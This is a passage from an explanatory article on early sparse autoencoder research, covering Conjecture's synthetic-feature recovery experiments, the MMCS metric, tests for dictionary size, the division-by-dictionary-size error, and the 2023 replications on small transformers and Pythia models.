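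Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A dictionary that contains half of the planted features exactly and matches the others only by chance scores about 0.6, and so does one in which every best match is 53 degrees off. A dictionary can even score 0.71 without containing any planted feature. This happens if the features form perpendicular pairs and each pair has one latent halfway between its two members, because the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. For this reason, Tom Lieberum asked in a comment on the report to see the distribution of the individual maxima. The reply was that this would be interesting.

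MMCS also has a flaw, which Conjecture acknowledged. It counts only the best match for each planted feature, so the other latents don't affect the score. If the dictionary in the table had ten more latents near 120 degrees, its MMCS would still be 0.83, even though it would contain eleven versions of one feature. Latents that match no planted feature don't lower the score either. In effect, MMCS measures how many of the true features the dictionary contains, but not what fraction of its latents match true features. The team planned to look for a better metric, partly because comparing every feature with every latent takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries.

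At the same time, Anthropic researchers were testing autoencoders on synthetic data with equally common, uncorrelated features. They measured recovery by the length of the difference between a learned vector and a true one. This measure works for vectors of any length but, as one of them wrote under the report, lacks a readable scale from 0 to 1.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 latents, one for each planted feature, the autoencoder recovered the features well when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and about 0.3. Conjecture called this range the "Goldilocks zone". MMCS fell on either side of it.

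Below the zone, the autoencoder reconstructed its input well but did not find the planted features. As an extreme example, a dictionary made of the 256 coordinate axes and their 256 opposites has exactly 512 latents and, with non-negative coefficients, reconstructs every vector perfectly. It is unrelated to the planted features, and its MMCS is at chance. It needs about 256 latents per input instead of 5, and its coefficients sum to roughly 16 on a typical vector, compared with about 2.5 for the planted features. A strong enough L1 penalty favors the smaller sum, but with a very weak one the autoencoder can learn almost any dictionary that reconstructs well.

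An experimenter therefore cannot tell from reconstruction error alone whether an autoencoder has found the right features. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when an autoencoder could use too few latents per input, a dictionary that mixed correlated features reconstructed the data better than one with the correct features, so selecting for low error would favor the wrong dictionary.

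Above the zone, the penalty suppresses the latents. If one feature is active at strength a and a latent points exactly along it, then with this loss and 512 latents the best coefficient is a − α/4 rather than a. The shortfall is 0.025 at α = 0.1 and 0.075 at α = 0.3, and the latent does not activate when the feature's strength is below the shortfall. At α = 4 the latent would never activate. Recovery deteriorated long before α reached 4, so this single-feature calculation explains why too strong a penalty does harm but not where the zone ends. Interference and the early stages of training, when no latent is well aligned yet, presumably matter as well.

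The team then varied the size of the dictionary, with the L1 coefficient fixed at 0.1. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, and MMCS declined only slowly beyond that. This mattered because nobody knows how many features a real network has. If a dictionary that is too large still contains the right directions, a researcher can choose a generous size. However, MMCS does not measure the number of surplus latents, so the result shows that the true features were present, but not that a user could tell them apart from the rest.

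When the team varied size and penalty together, larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients. One therefore has to search over both settings at once.

Another experiment trained denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a copy with random noise added, with or without the sparsity penalty. Conjecture cited a 2022 paper by Bricken and colleagues as evidence that such networks learn sparse features. This is plausibly because noise activates latents that should be inactive, so training favours more negative biases, which keep them inactive. In this experiment, all planted features were equally common and uncorrelated, and the dictionary had 512 latents.

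With the right amount of noise, the denoising autoencoders also recovered the planted features. The team had hoped a little noise would widen the range of workable L1 coefficients and make that range easier to find, but the noise level and the L1 coefficient hardly affected each other. The workable range was also narrower for noise levels than for L1 coefficients, and MMCS was usually very slightly lower with noise than without it. The team left noise out of the remaining experiments.

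### The surprise and the existing theory

The recovery was a "slight surprise" to the researchers at Conjecture, and a couple of others working on the problem had not taken it for granted either. The coordinate-axes example shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well with the wrong directions, and there was no obvious guarantee that a simple penalty and ordinary training would avoid such dictionaries.

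Wright and Ma's proof about L1 minimisation supported the opposite conclusion, but it concerns the solution of an optimisation problem. A sparse autoencoder has to estimate all the coefficients in one pass, rather than solve that problem separately for each input, and it has to learn the dictionary at the same time. Its loss can also have many local minima, and training might stop in a bad one.

The team also cited a 2022 paper by Whittington and colleagues, which showed that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negativity. The experiment meets both conditions because few features are active at once and ReLU never produces a negative coefficient. This result is more closely related to the sparse autoencoder than a proof about L1 minimisation is. But as the team summarised them, neither result guaranteed that this architecture, trained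 by gradient descent on this loss, would find 512 overlapping directions in 256 dimensions. The experiment provided evidence for that case, at one level of superposition and sparsity.

The team said they published early mainly to share that "no fancy sparse coding methods" were needed to recover the features, at least on toy data.

### Objections to the synthetic data

The comments under the report focused on whether the synthetic data resembled activations from a real network. This mattered because the same autoencoder had given much less clear results on a small language model in the second half of the report.

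Charlie Steiner thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few. Lieberum called the ratio very favourable and thought real networks probably have strongly interfering superposition. Conjecture had listed the low ratio as a possible weakness of the data. The reply to Lieberum went further, saying that strong interference was clearly the right setting for real networks and probably explained much of the mismatch with the language model.

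With random directions, however, the typical interference depends on how many features are active at once relative to the number of dimensions, and hardly at all on the total number of features. If the data had 5,120 planted features instead of 512 but still only 5 active per vector, the typical false signal would remain 0.08, and the estimated cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour would rise only from 0.22 to 0.26. If the proportion of active features stayed the same instead, about 50 would be active at once and the false signal would be about 0.25, half the average strength of a real one, which would make the test much harder. Sharkey and colleagues left higher levels of superposition for later in their early 2023 update.

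Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that every planted feature had the same scale, with strengths between 0 and 1, and saw no reason to expect this in a real network. The team agreed that there was "no principled reason for it" and proposed letting the typical strength decay from feature to feature, as the frequency already did. Because the reconstruction error is squared, missing a feature one tenth as strong as another adds only a hundredth as much to the error. The penalty also subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient, which removes a far larger share of the weaker feature's signal. With equal scales, the synthetic data therefore lacked the faint features that the autoencoder would be most likely to miss.

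Greenblatt also asked why the directions were random. The team could have trained a toy superposition model, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and tried to extract the features from that. They replied that the shapes in those models are approximately sets of points as far apart as possible on a sphere, and that random points in 256 dimensions achieve nearly the same thing without training another large matrix. This is reasonable for the typical angle between two features, but not for which features end up near each other. In the toy superposition models, a feature's direction depended on which other features it occurred with, and random placement removes that link. Many features in those models also formed antipodal pairs, which are practically impossible among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions.

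The team later said this feedback had made them less confident in how they had generated their data, though they were unsure whether it mattered for these experiments. They also liked Greenblatt's suggestion to train a small network to compute with features in superposition and then decode its activations. The true features would still be known, but training would determine how they were arranged in the activations.

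Another reader questioned the correlations. The procedure correlates the probabilities of two features, but then decides independently whether each one is active. The team confirmed that once the probabilities are fixed, knowing that one feature is active provides no information about the other.

The team described taking "a single sample" from the normal distribution, and how much correlation remains depends on what that means. If one sample served the whole dataset, the features were fully independent. If each vector had its own sample, some correlation remains because two features with linked probabilities are both more likely on the same vectors, but the effect is slight. If the underlying normal variables have variance 1, even two perfectly correlated ones produce features that occur together only a third more often than independent features would. For features that are each active on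 1% of inputs, the presence of one raises the probability of the other from 1% to about 1.3%. A feature for French text and a feature for gendered nouns would presumably be linked far more tightly.

The successful recovery is therefore weak evidence about correlated features, and Conjecture said it had not explored different levels of correlation. In the 2024 blog post *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2*, autoencoders trained on the correlated version of the data had better reconstruction but slightly lower MMCS than those trained on the uncorrelated version. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) combines correlated firing, varied magnitudes and hierarchies of features in its synthetic data, and no sparse autoencoder tested on it was perfect.

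The data also contained no background noise, as the team noted, and each feature had one exact direction, whereas a feature in a real network might be better described by a spread of directions. The planted directions had negative entries, but the language model activations the team studied were mostly positive.

One commenter proposed testing the method where it ought to fail, by training the autoencoder on data without many features, such as a dozen clusters or random points in a square, and checking whether it still produced many apparent features. The 512-feature experiment could not reveal such false positives, because its data did contain sparse features and surplus latents do not affect MMCS. The team said they would be curious to see the results.

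Lieberum's broadest request was that the team justify its assumptions. He suggested measuring the distribution of a real network's activations and building the synthetic data to match, because otherwise it would be hard to tell which assumption was wrong when the method failed on a language model. The team accepted the criticism. They had avoided assumptions specific to one type of layer because they wanted a method that would also work on others, but they planned to examine the real distribution before the next round of experiments.

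## Judging recovery when the true features are unknown

MMCS compares a dictionary with planted features, so nobody can calculate it for a language model, whose true features are unknown. Training a sparse autoencoder on real activations still requires choosing an L1 coefficient and a dictionary size, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the choice was right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found, on synthetic data, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery of the true features.

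Conjecture therefore looked for signs of success that a researcher could observe without knowing the features. The team tried these on the synthetic activations, where they already knew the best settings were about 512 latents and an L1 coefficient between 0.03 and 0.3. They developed three tests in case one failed because real data differed from the synthetic data.

### Dead latents

A dead latent usually stays dead because ReLU holds its output at zero, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss and training doesn't change them. If the data contain 512 features and the dictionary has 2,048 latents, about 1,500 latents have no feature of their own, and the L1 penalty should push their activations towards zero. The dictionary size at which dead latents first appear would then estimate the number of features.

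On the synthetic data, dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than planted features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that produced no dead latents were within the range where recovery was best.

The count depends on how long one waits for a latent to activate. Conjecture called a latent dead if it had not activated in a fixed number of recent batches. A feature that is active on one input in a million appears only about once every 3,900 batches of 256, so its latent would look dead over any much shorter period. Surplus latents can also stay alive by responding to noise, to a common combination of features or to a feature that another latent already represents. A weak penalty does little to deactivate them. In the dictionary of coordinate axes described earlier, all 512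 latents activate regularly, but none matches a planted feature.

### Flat regions in the losses

The second test used both parts of the loss. As the team raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a wide range, then jumped. The L1 loss also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero when no latents activated. MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped, and the team named this pattern "loss stickiness".

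They observed this but did not derive it. A plausible explanation is that once the dictionary matches the planted features, a somewhat stronger penalty would not produce a sparser description that reconstructs the data equally well. Neither loss would then change much until latents begin to stop activating.

To search over dictionary size as well, the team took the logarithm of each loss, put both on the same scale and added them together. A peak in this sum was supposed to mark the best L1 coefficient for each dictionary size. A dictionary with too few latents would have no peak, because any sparsity would harm its reconstruction. But the right size was hard to read from the plot even on synthetic data, and when the losses are added, a fall in one can mask a rise in the other. Charlie Steiner called the plot "cursed" in the comments, and the person who replied agreed that looking at each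 loss separately was probably better.

The plots also had a diagonal line marking where the penalty became too strong. Steiner saw no reason why adding useless latents should move this line and suspected that the code was rescaling the loss. The cause was the division by dictionary size described earlier, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly". In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported that the diagonal disappeared without this division, and that one coefficient then worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

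### Agreement between dictionaries

The third test calculates MMCS between two learned dictionaries of different sizes, with the smaller one in place of the planted features. The premise is that there is only one way for a dictionary to be right and many ways for it to be wrong, so two autoencoders that start from different random weights are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If they learn the same directions, those directions are probably the true ones.

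Conjecture worked out what to expect in four cases.

| Dictionary sizes | Expected agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Highest | Both contain the true features |
| One too small | Lower | The small dictionary blends features or omits the rarer ones |
| One right, one too large | About as high as when both are right | Each true feature has a match, and the larger dictionary's surplus latents do not count |
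| Both too large | Intermediate | Surplus latents in the smaller dictionary have no good match |

If half of the smaller dictionary's latents are dead and match the larger dictionary only by chance, the agreement is about 0.6. On the synthetic data, agreement peaked at the right dictionary size and the best L1 coefficient, as the team had predicted.

The premise is weakest where both autoencoders are prone to the same mistake. They share a loss function and a dataset, so their errors are not independent. For example, the L1 penalty encourages merging two features that usually appear together into one latent. Both dictionaries could do this and agree perfectly on the merged latent.

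A small dictionary can also pass the test. If it contains only the 256 most common features but represents them exactly, each of its latents has a perfect match in a larger dictionary, and the agreement is 1. The team includes this kind of dictionary in its table of cases but assumes that its score will be lower. A real network may also have more than one reasonable dictionary. A small one might have a single latent for dogs where a larger one has a latent for each breed, and low agreement would then not mean that either had failed.

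### The first trial on a language model

Conjecture applied the tests to a six-layer, 31-million-parameter transformer it had trained on Wikipedia text. A vector called the residual stream carries information between a transformer's layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The residual stream had 256 dimensions, and each MLP had 1,024 neurons. The team trained autoencoders on the MLP activations, with dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents, and mainly discussed the second layer, which they considered roughly representative.

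The plots for the synthetic data looked quite different from those for the model's activations, so the synthetic data was not a good imitation. Dictionaries trained on the model's activations had no dead latents, even with 102,400 latents. Taken at face value, this meant that the layer represented more features than the largest dictionary could hold.

The losses had no clear peak. They dropped sharply at about 1,024 latents and were flat over a wide range of L1 coefficients for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents. The drop at 1,024 is probably weak evidence about features, because the layer has 1,024 neurons with mostly positive activations. A dictionary with one latent per neuron could reconstruct such activations almost perfectly, whether or not the layer used superposition.

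The average agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Random directions would give about 0.15 for 102,400 latents in 1,024 dimensions, so the dictionaries had something in common, but an average of 0.4 could arise in different ways. Perhaps 30% of the latents had a near-perfect match and the rest matched only by chance, or every latent's best match could have been about 66 degrees away. In the smaller transformer that *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* studied, the scores fell into two groups, one of near-identical latents and one at the level of random vectors.

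A researcher at Anthropic commented that their team, like Conjecture, had found clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but none on real data, and called this an important unsolved problem.

### Possible causes of the mismatch

The simplest explanations concerned the autoencoders. Conjecture suggested that even the largest dictionary might have been too small, or that the latents were still changing even though the losses had nearly stopped falling. In that case, it might help to train for longer, or to train several dictionaries from different starting points and average their most similar latents.

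The team's other explanations were the weaknesses of the synthetic data described earlier, such as the lack of noise and the single exact direction for each feature, and that feature frequencies might have varied too little. The team could test most of these explanations by adding noise, shifting each planted direction slightly every time it was used, or drawing directions with only positive entries, to match MLP activations. They could also study the residual stream, where activations may be positive or negative.

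Noise could explain two of the results, since it would give surplus latents something to respond to and could cause different dictionaries to learn different directions. If features have no consistent direction, the method has a more serious problem, because there is no single correct dictionary to find.

Conjecture also proposed training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, which needs fewer features than language. If the tests worked there, the trouble with the language model would more likely come from the amount of superposition than from something peculiar to MLPs.

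Another reader asked whether the team had measured the losses on the training data, since an autoencoder can use many latents to overfit noise. The team had, and replied that too little data was a likely cause of some of the problems. The sizes of the autoencoder and the dataset support this explanation. An autoencoder with 102,400 latents on 1,024 neurons has about 210 million weights, roughly 400 times as many as the MLP it analyses and seven times as many as the whole language model. The team had collected about 15 million activation vectors for a layer, so a feature active once in a million tokens would appear only about 15 times.

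### The April 2023 update

Sharkey and colleagues changed both the synthetic data and the language model in their April 2023 update. Besides the power-law frequencies mentioned earlier, the new data had 512 planted features in 64 dimensions. The new model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions. The team trained the autoencoders on the 64 neurons of its third layer.

The plots for the synthetic data and the language model now looked much more alike. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and suspected that the autoencoders in the first trial had been severely undertrained. This is plausible, since an autoencoder for 64 neurons is far easier to train fully than one for 1,024. But the team had changed both the synthetic data and the language model, so the better match does not show which change mattered. *[Replication]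 Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* found mixed evidence on undertraining. Agreement between dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever fully converge.

The slides marked loss stickiness as "deprecated". When asked why, the team said they had no theoretical reason. They added that their way of combining the losses was poor and that, of the three tests, this one made it hardest to tell full recovery from partial recovery.

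The team also tried to find out what the latents represented by reading the text that activated them most strongly, and labelled a random sample of 31. Some labels were specific: full stops after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", Greek letters, commas after numbers, the 9 in dates such as 19xx, and patients in a medical context. The team marked six latents as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to equations and to fragments of words about the brain. Several others had labels that joined unrelated things, such as "parking" with "Im", or "rational" with terrorism. One latent seemed broken or dead.

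From labels like these, Sharkey and colleagues estimated that roughly 600 latents were monosemantic and easy to label. A latent's strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is, because they omit whatever activates it weakly. The team had not yet compared the latents with individual neurons or random directions, which they listed as a next step, so it is unclear how much of the apparent meaning came from the autoencoder.

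### The estimate of 100,000 features

The most widely noticed number from the first trial was an estimate that the small language model had over 100,000 features in superposition. Conjecture described the evidence as "very weak, tentative" but called the figure a lower bound. That would mean 400 features per dimension of the residual stream. If larger models had a similar ratio, extracting their features might cost more than training them, and the team said building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive.

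The team gave two reasons why the figure was not absurd. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the model's vocabulary alone had 50,304 entries. But the compressed sensing limit described earlier is stricter. If its unknown constant is 1, a 256-dimensional space could hold 100,000 features only if each were active on less than about 0.03% of inputs. Features of language could be that rare, but nobody had measured how often they are active.

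The claim of a lower bound was harder to defend. It holds only if every living latent represents a different real feature. The low agreement between dictionaries was consistent with all of them being too small, but it was equally consistent with unfinished training. If training was unfinished, the absence of dead latents is not evidence of how many features there are.

Later estimates were much lower. The April update gave a range of 512 to 1,024 features in 64 neurons, or 8 to 16 per neuron. If the ratio stayed the same, the first model's 1,024-neuron layer would have about 8,000 to 16,000 features. In July 2023, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* gave the same range for the number of features its author expected to be learnable in one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with more than twice as many parameters as the first model. *Explaining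 "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, from June 2023, treated the number of features in Conjecture's model as unknown.

In a later review posted under the report, Sharkey called the language model results underwhelming and said he strongly suspected undertraining. He had the impression that many people had read too much into the figure of 100,000 despite the caveats, and he regretted giving a specific number. He thought that leaving out either the figure or the language model results could have prevented the misunderstanding.

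## Independent replications of the synthetic result, 2023

In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith repeated Conjecture's experiment with synthetic activations. They released their code with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* because the original code was proprietary. Their post also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai, but gives no details of either.

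### How independent the replications were

Cunningham and Riggs Smith compared their results with Conjecture's on three measures: the MMCS with the planted features, the number of dead latents, and the MMCS between each dictionary and larger ones. Lee Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné gave them some of the code that generates the data. Peigné had worked on sparse autoencoders under Sharkey's supervision at SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Sharkey later supervised the paper that grew out of the replication, as he noted in his review under Conjecture's report.

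The replication makes it unlikely that the recovery came from a programming error at Conjecture or from a setting that its report left out. It is weaker evidence that the synthetic data was sound, because the replication probably shared any flaws in the recipe for the synthetic activations, including the weaknesses that readers had already pointed out. A second success on the same kind of data also cannot show that a language model's activations fit the sparse coding assumption.

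Bricken's work was more independent of Conjecture's, though he had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report and the Conjecture researchers later commented on Anthropic's work. The closest written account of his work is a note by Bricken and five colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal results. They generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original components.

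They did this with an algorithm close to the standard method of optimal directions, not with an autoencoder. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed and finds sparse coefficients for each vector by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty. It then holds the coefficients fixed and finds the dictionary that minimises the squared error. MMCS was highest when the dictionary had as many elements as there were true components. This confirms that sparse coding can recover planted features from such data, but it doesn't test Conjecture's more surprising claim that a simple autoencoder can do so.

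In the note, Anthropic's researchers also proposed a way to find the right dictionary size when the true features are unknown. They estimated how much information it takes to write down both the dictionary and the coefficients. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it can make the coefficients sparser, so they take less. On the synthetic data, dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error. The researchers thought that finding the same pattern in a real network would be significant evidence that the network has "real features".

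In the same collection, two of them wrote that the team had found sparse autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than the alternating algorithm. Conjecture's results had looked more reassuring, with L1 coefficients working across a tenfold range.

Shai does not appear to have published an account of his replication, so other researchers cannot check what it confirmed.

### Starting the dictionary from the data

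Peigné also ran his own experiments on synthetic data to try to speed up training by giving the autoencoder a better starting point. In their April 2023 slides, Sharkey and colleagues listed this work as done, and Peigné published it that September in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*.

His method, informed initialisation, relies on the data being sparse. If a vector contains only a few features, it points partly towards the strongest of them. Suppose five perpendicular features are active at strengths 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their sum has length 1.28, so its cosine with the strongest feature is 0.9/1.28, or about 0.70. A sample of raw data vectors should therefore be a better initial dictionary than arbitrary directions.

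Peigné tested this with 256, 512 and 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, always with one latent per feature. Dictionaries initialised with raw data vectors started at an MMCS of about 0.65, compared with less than 0.30 for Conjecture's orthogonal initialisation. An MMCS of 0.65 can therefore arise before any training, which is another reason to distrust intermediate scores.

The head start did not last. With 256 or 1,024 features, the raw-data dictionaries reached an MMCS of 0.95 sooner on average, but with 512 features the orthogonal ones did. The orthogonal dictionaries always moved from 0.95 to 0.99 faster. A comment under *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* had already reported that the two approaches reach full recovery at about the same time.

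Peigné suspected that rare features caused the delay, because a random sample either misses them or contains them only alongside stronger, more common ones. He therefore built part of the initial dictionary from vectors likely to reveal rare features. In one version, he clustered the data and subtracted the centre of a cluster from one of its members, hoping to leave a rare feature. In another, he used an outlier detector to pick out unusual vectors.

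With 512 features, the cluster method reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than orthogonal initialisation when its vectors made up 5% of the dictionary. But the results were erratic. The outlier detector beat orthogonal initialisation when its vectors made up 10% or 20% of the dictionary, but not when they made up 15%. Peigné called the results "a bit weird and not very conclusive" and had no time to run this comparison with 1,024 features.

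The autoencoders reached 0.99 with four times as many features as dimensions, which matters more for replication than the speed. Conjecture's first experiment had used twice as many features as dimensions. Riggs Smith thought the method could also be used to restart dead latents from vectors that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

### The division by dictionary size

While extending their replication to a language model, Cunningham and Riggs Smith found that dividing the L1 penalty by dictionary size had produced the diagonal line on Conjecture's plots and made it seem that larger dictionaries need larger coefficients. Robert Huben, who was working with them, drew a diagram showing that the line followed a constant ratio between the coefficient and dictionary size. Sharkey, writing from memory, later credited Riggs Smith with finding the problem.

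In Conjecture's loss, the penalty is (α/J)‖c‖₁, where J is the number of latents, so a larger dictionary gets a smaller penalty for the same activations and α. Suppose one dictionary has 512 latents that exactly match the 512 planted features, and a second has those 512 plus 3,584 that stay at zero, for a total of 4,096. For an input with five active features at an average strength of 0.5, the activations sum to about 2.5 in both dictionaries, but the second dictionary's penalty is one-eighth of the first's.

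| | 512 latents | 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on this input at α = 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00006 |
| α that gives a penalty of 0.00049 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| α at which a latent ignores a lone feature of strength 1 | 4 | 32 |

The last row uses the same calculation as before for a single active feature, with 256 dimensions. Each threshold rises in proportion to the number of latents, which produces a straight diagonal on logarithmic axes. Without the division, the lines became vertical.

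Conjecture averaged the activations over the dictionary to keep the balance between the two losses steady as the dictionary grew. But if the number of true features is fixed, the sum of the activations already stays about the same, because surplus latents add nothing to it. Averaging therefore changes the balance as the dictionary grows.

The error does not affect the main result, because Conjecture tested different L1 coefficients at a fixed size of 512 latents. When it compared sizes, it kept α at 0.1, so the penalty on 4,096 latents was equivalent to a coefficient of 0.0125 on 512, below the range where recovery was best. Recovery was still nearly complete at that size, so the lower end of that range must not have been a strict limit. The weaker penalty may explain part of the slow decline in MMCS for even larger dictionaries.

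The penalty's dependence on the number of latents may also have affected how many were dead. For any given α, the penalty on Conjecture's language model was 100 times weaker with 102,400 latents than with 1,024. The team tried a range of coefficients, so this doesn't fully explain the lack of dead latents, but it is another reason to doubt that their absence implied 100,000 features.

The replicators had copied the same mistaken division into their own code along with the rest of the method, and they noticed it only when they compared many dictionaries of different sizes.

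### A second small transformer

Two weeks after the synthetic replication, Cunningham and Riggs Smith reported that they had also reproduced the core results of Conjecture's April update on a small transformer. They trained their own model, twice as wide as Conjecture's, with six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 170 possible next tokens.

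Autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes were trained on the 128 neurons of one layer. Most latents in the 512-latent dictionary had a nearly identical counterpart in the larger dictionaries. The autoencoders therefore consistently found well over 128 directions, more than principal component analysis could return for this layer.

Larger dictionaries agreed less on average, but the average was misleading because the similarity scores had two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Most latents had either an almost exact match or none.

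Huben studied the lower peak in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, published later that month. He used six autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 latents, trained with the same L1 coefficient but from different random starting points. He scored the latents of each smaller dictionary against a larger one, repeated the calculation with random vectors in place of both dictionaries, and compared the scores below 0.5.

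The two distributions looked almost the same. The chance formula given earlier predicts a typical score of 0.38 for a random direction compared with 8,192 others in 128 dimensions. The formula slightly overestimates, so a peak near 0.3 is roughly what chance would produce.

Huben measured the resemblance with the earthmover distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. The scores of the learned latents were at most about twice as far from the random sets as the random sets were from one another. To check that the test could detect small differences, he doubled the size of the larger random dictionary to 16,384. By the chance formula, this shifts the typical score by only about 0.014, but the resulting distribution was much further from all the others. The test was therefore sensitive enough, and the unmatched latents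 still looked random. The resemblance was weaker for the dictionary with 512 latents.

The number of matched latents grew with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster. More than 90% of the latents in the dictionary of 256 had a match, compared with less than 25% of those in the dictionary of 4,096.

Huben suggested that the unmatched latents might be dead, respond to noise, or represent real features that the larger dictionary had missed. He had no evidence favouring any one of these explanations. But Cunningham and Riggs Smith had noticed that many of the unmatched latents in a dictionary of 2,048 never activated, so dead latents probably account for much of the lower peak.

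Another of Huben's results is some evidence against the idea that his larger dictionaries missed real features. When he compared the dictionary of 1,024 latents with two larger ones, the latents that had a match in one larger dictionary usually had a match in the other. If the larger dictionaries had missed features by accident, more latents should have matched only one of them. Very rare features could still be missing from both.

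A match between dictionaries does not show that a latent means anything, and Huben left that question open. The replicators looked at the text that most strongly activated some of the matched latents, and many of these latents seemed to have clear themes. One responded to letters used as variables in equations.

### Features spread across neurons

The replicators also checked how many neurons each learned direction involved. In some toy models that compute with features in superposition, each feature uses only a few neurons, which helps the non-linear activation function remove interference. If the small transformer worked this way, most entries of a learned direction would be close to zero. The L1 penalty limits how many latents are active at once, not how many neurons each latent involves, so it does not encourage this.

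They measured the spread with the Simpson diversity index, which gives an effective number of neurons. For a direction v, one version of the index is

N = (Σᵢ|vᵢ|)² / Σᵢvᵢ²

A direction along a single neuron has N = 1, and one with equal weight on all 128 neurons has N = 128. For a random direction, the formula gives about 128 × 2/π, or 81, close to the average of 82 that the replicators reported. The learned latents were slightly more spread out than random directions, with only two clear exceptions. Latents with a close match in larger dictionaries averaged 85, and the others averaged 83.

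The transformer results differ from those of the toy models, and there is more than one possible cause. The transformer may not compute with features in the way the toy models suggest, or the autoencoder may have found reproducible directions that are not the units the MLP computes with. The transformer was also very small and weak, so larger models might behave differently.

The replicators next wanted to measure how interpretable the latents were and compare them with individual neurons and with the output of older methods such as principal component analysis. They planned to have a language model write and score the explanations, at about 20 cents per query, and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for it.

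## Sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, September 2023

OpenAI funded the replicators' automated scoring by granting them credits for its models. Cunningham, Riggs Smith and Huben, joined by Aidan Ewart and supervised by Sharkey, spent the summer of 2023 training sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of public language models from the research group EleutherAI. They released their paper on 15 September, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2024.

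### Two posts from July

Riggs Smith's post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, from 5 July, still relied on agreement between dictionaries. He trained autoencoders on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP in Pythia-70M. One latent with a close match in a second dictionary responded to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. He also tested it on text other than its strongest examples. Its activation was only 0.14 on the phrase "$100 billion tariff", compared with 5 on a dollar sign in a mathematical passage, and adding the word "sold" sharply reduced its activation. The latent's direction involved between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so the autoencoder had not just copied one neuron.

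He also spent about two minutes on each of the 70 latents with the best agreement. Most of the poorly matched latents he tried to check were dead. But when he trained other dictionaries on more data, he found meaningful latents that had no counterpart in a second dictionary, so poor agreement did not prove that a latent was meaningless.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, from 17 July, used language models instead of a human reader and compared the latents with neurons and other directions. It covered one MLP and one point in the residual stream. The September paper extended the comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M.

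### The change in set-up

| | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Synthetic, then MLPs of a 31-million-parameter model | Mainly the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
| Dimensions | 256 (synthetic), 1,024 (MLP) | 512 (70M), 1,024 (410M) |
| Latents per dimension | 2 in most synthetic runs, up to 100 for the MLP | 0.5 to 8 |
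| Text | Wikipedia | The Pile, a large public collection of text |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate matrices | One shared matrix |
| L1 penalty | Divided by dictionary size | Not divided |
| Main test | MMCS with planted features | Automated interpretability scores |

The autoencoder differed from the generic one described earlier only in its "tied weights", meaning that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder:

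c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M has length 1 and is one candidate feature. Cunningham and colleagues used M in both the encoder and the decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be similar to the direction that represents it. Sharing the matrix also halves the memory needed and leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. But each latent then picks up interference from every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, and only the bias can remove it. The team saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLPs.

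For the main results, the L1 coefficient α was 0.00086 on the residual stream and 0.00032 on MLPs. These values aren't comparable with Conjecture's range of 0.03 to 0.3, because Conjecture averaged both terms of its loss and because the appropriate α depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten makes the squared error a hundred times larger but the L1 penalty only ten times larger, so α must also be ten times larger to keep the same balance.

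The team chose α by counting how many latents stayed active, one of Conjecture's three tests. With suitable settings, a residual stream dictionary could have at least four times as many latents as the stream had dimensions before some latents became inactive. Training typically used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

### Scoring explanations

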